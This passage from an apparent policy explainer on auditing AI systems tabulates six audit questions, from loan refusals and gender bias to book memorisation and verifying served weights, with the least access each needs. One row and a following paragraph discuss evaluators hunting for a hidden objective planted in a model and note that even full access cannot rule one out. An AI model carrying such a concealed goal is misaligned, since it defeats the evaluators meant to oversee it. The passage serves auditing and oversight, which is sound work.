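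If researchers have no agreement with a company, it may sue them for breaching its terms of service. Several of those who wrote to NTIA proposed legal protection for research into AI risks.

### Six questions and the access they need

The table lists six questions and the least access that would answer each one. The person who asks a question is often not the one who needs the access.

| Question | Who wants to know | Least access needed | What to hand on |
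|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse this loan? | The applicant | For an examiner: queries to the version that decided, and the data the lender entered | The data and several counterfactuals that the examiner has checked |
| Do a lender's decisions depend on gender? | A regulator | Queries with many applications that differ in stated gender, names and other signs | The size of the difference, with the applications used |
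| Does the model carry a hidden objective? | A safety evaluator | Large-scale queries, fine-tuning, activations and training records | A report on the methods used and how often they find planted objectives |
| Did the model memorise this book? | The author or a court | Token probabilities for this book and a comparison book | The share of the book above a stated threshold, with the comparison |
| Is the company serving the model that evaluators tested? | A customer or regulator | A commitment to the tested weights, with a proof or attestation for the answers | The proof or attestation |
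| Did a company pick a model to suit its case? | Its opponent in court | A plan registered before training, with the data and code | An expert's finding on whether the company followed the plan |

Determining whether a model has a hidden objective requires the most access, and the answer is the least certain. Queries alone may uncover an objective, as they often did in AuditBench, and the evaluator can then stop. If queries find nothing, the evaluator needs the other forms of access listed for this question, and even those can't rule out a hidden objective.

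For the book, the developer could calculate the token probabilities on its own servers, but the author would then have to trust that it had loaded the version in dispute. An enclave could verify the version with little overhead. A proof could too, if the proof system covered token probabilities as well as the chosen tokens.

An explanation and a proof could work best together in the loan case. If the lender had committed to its model before the application arrived, it could give the applicant two proofs, one that the committed model returns a refusal for their real data, and another that it approves the same data without the missed payments. Credit models are much smaller than language models, so the proofs should take little computation. The applicant could check this counterfactual without an examiner and without seeing the weights. They would still need someone to look for counterfactuals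 that the lender had left out.
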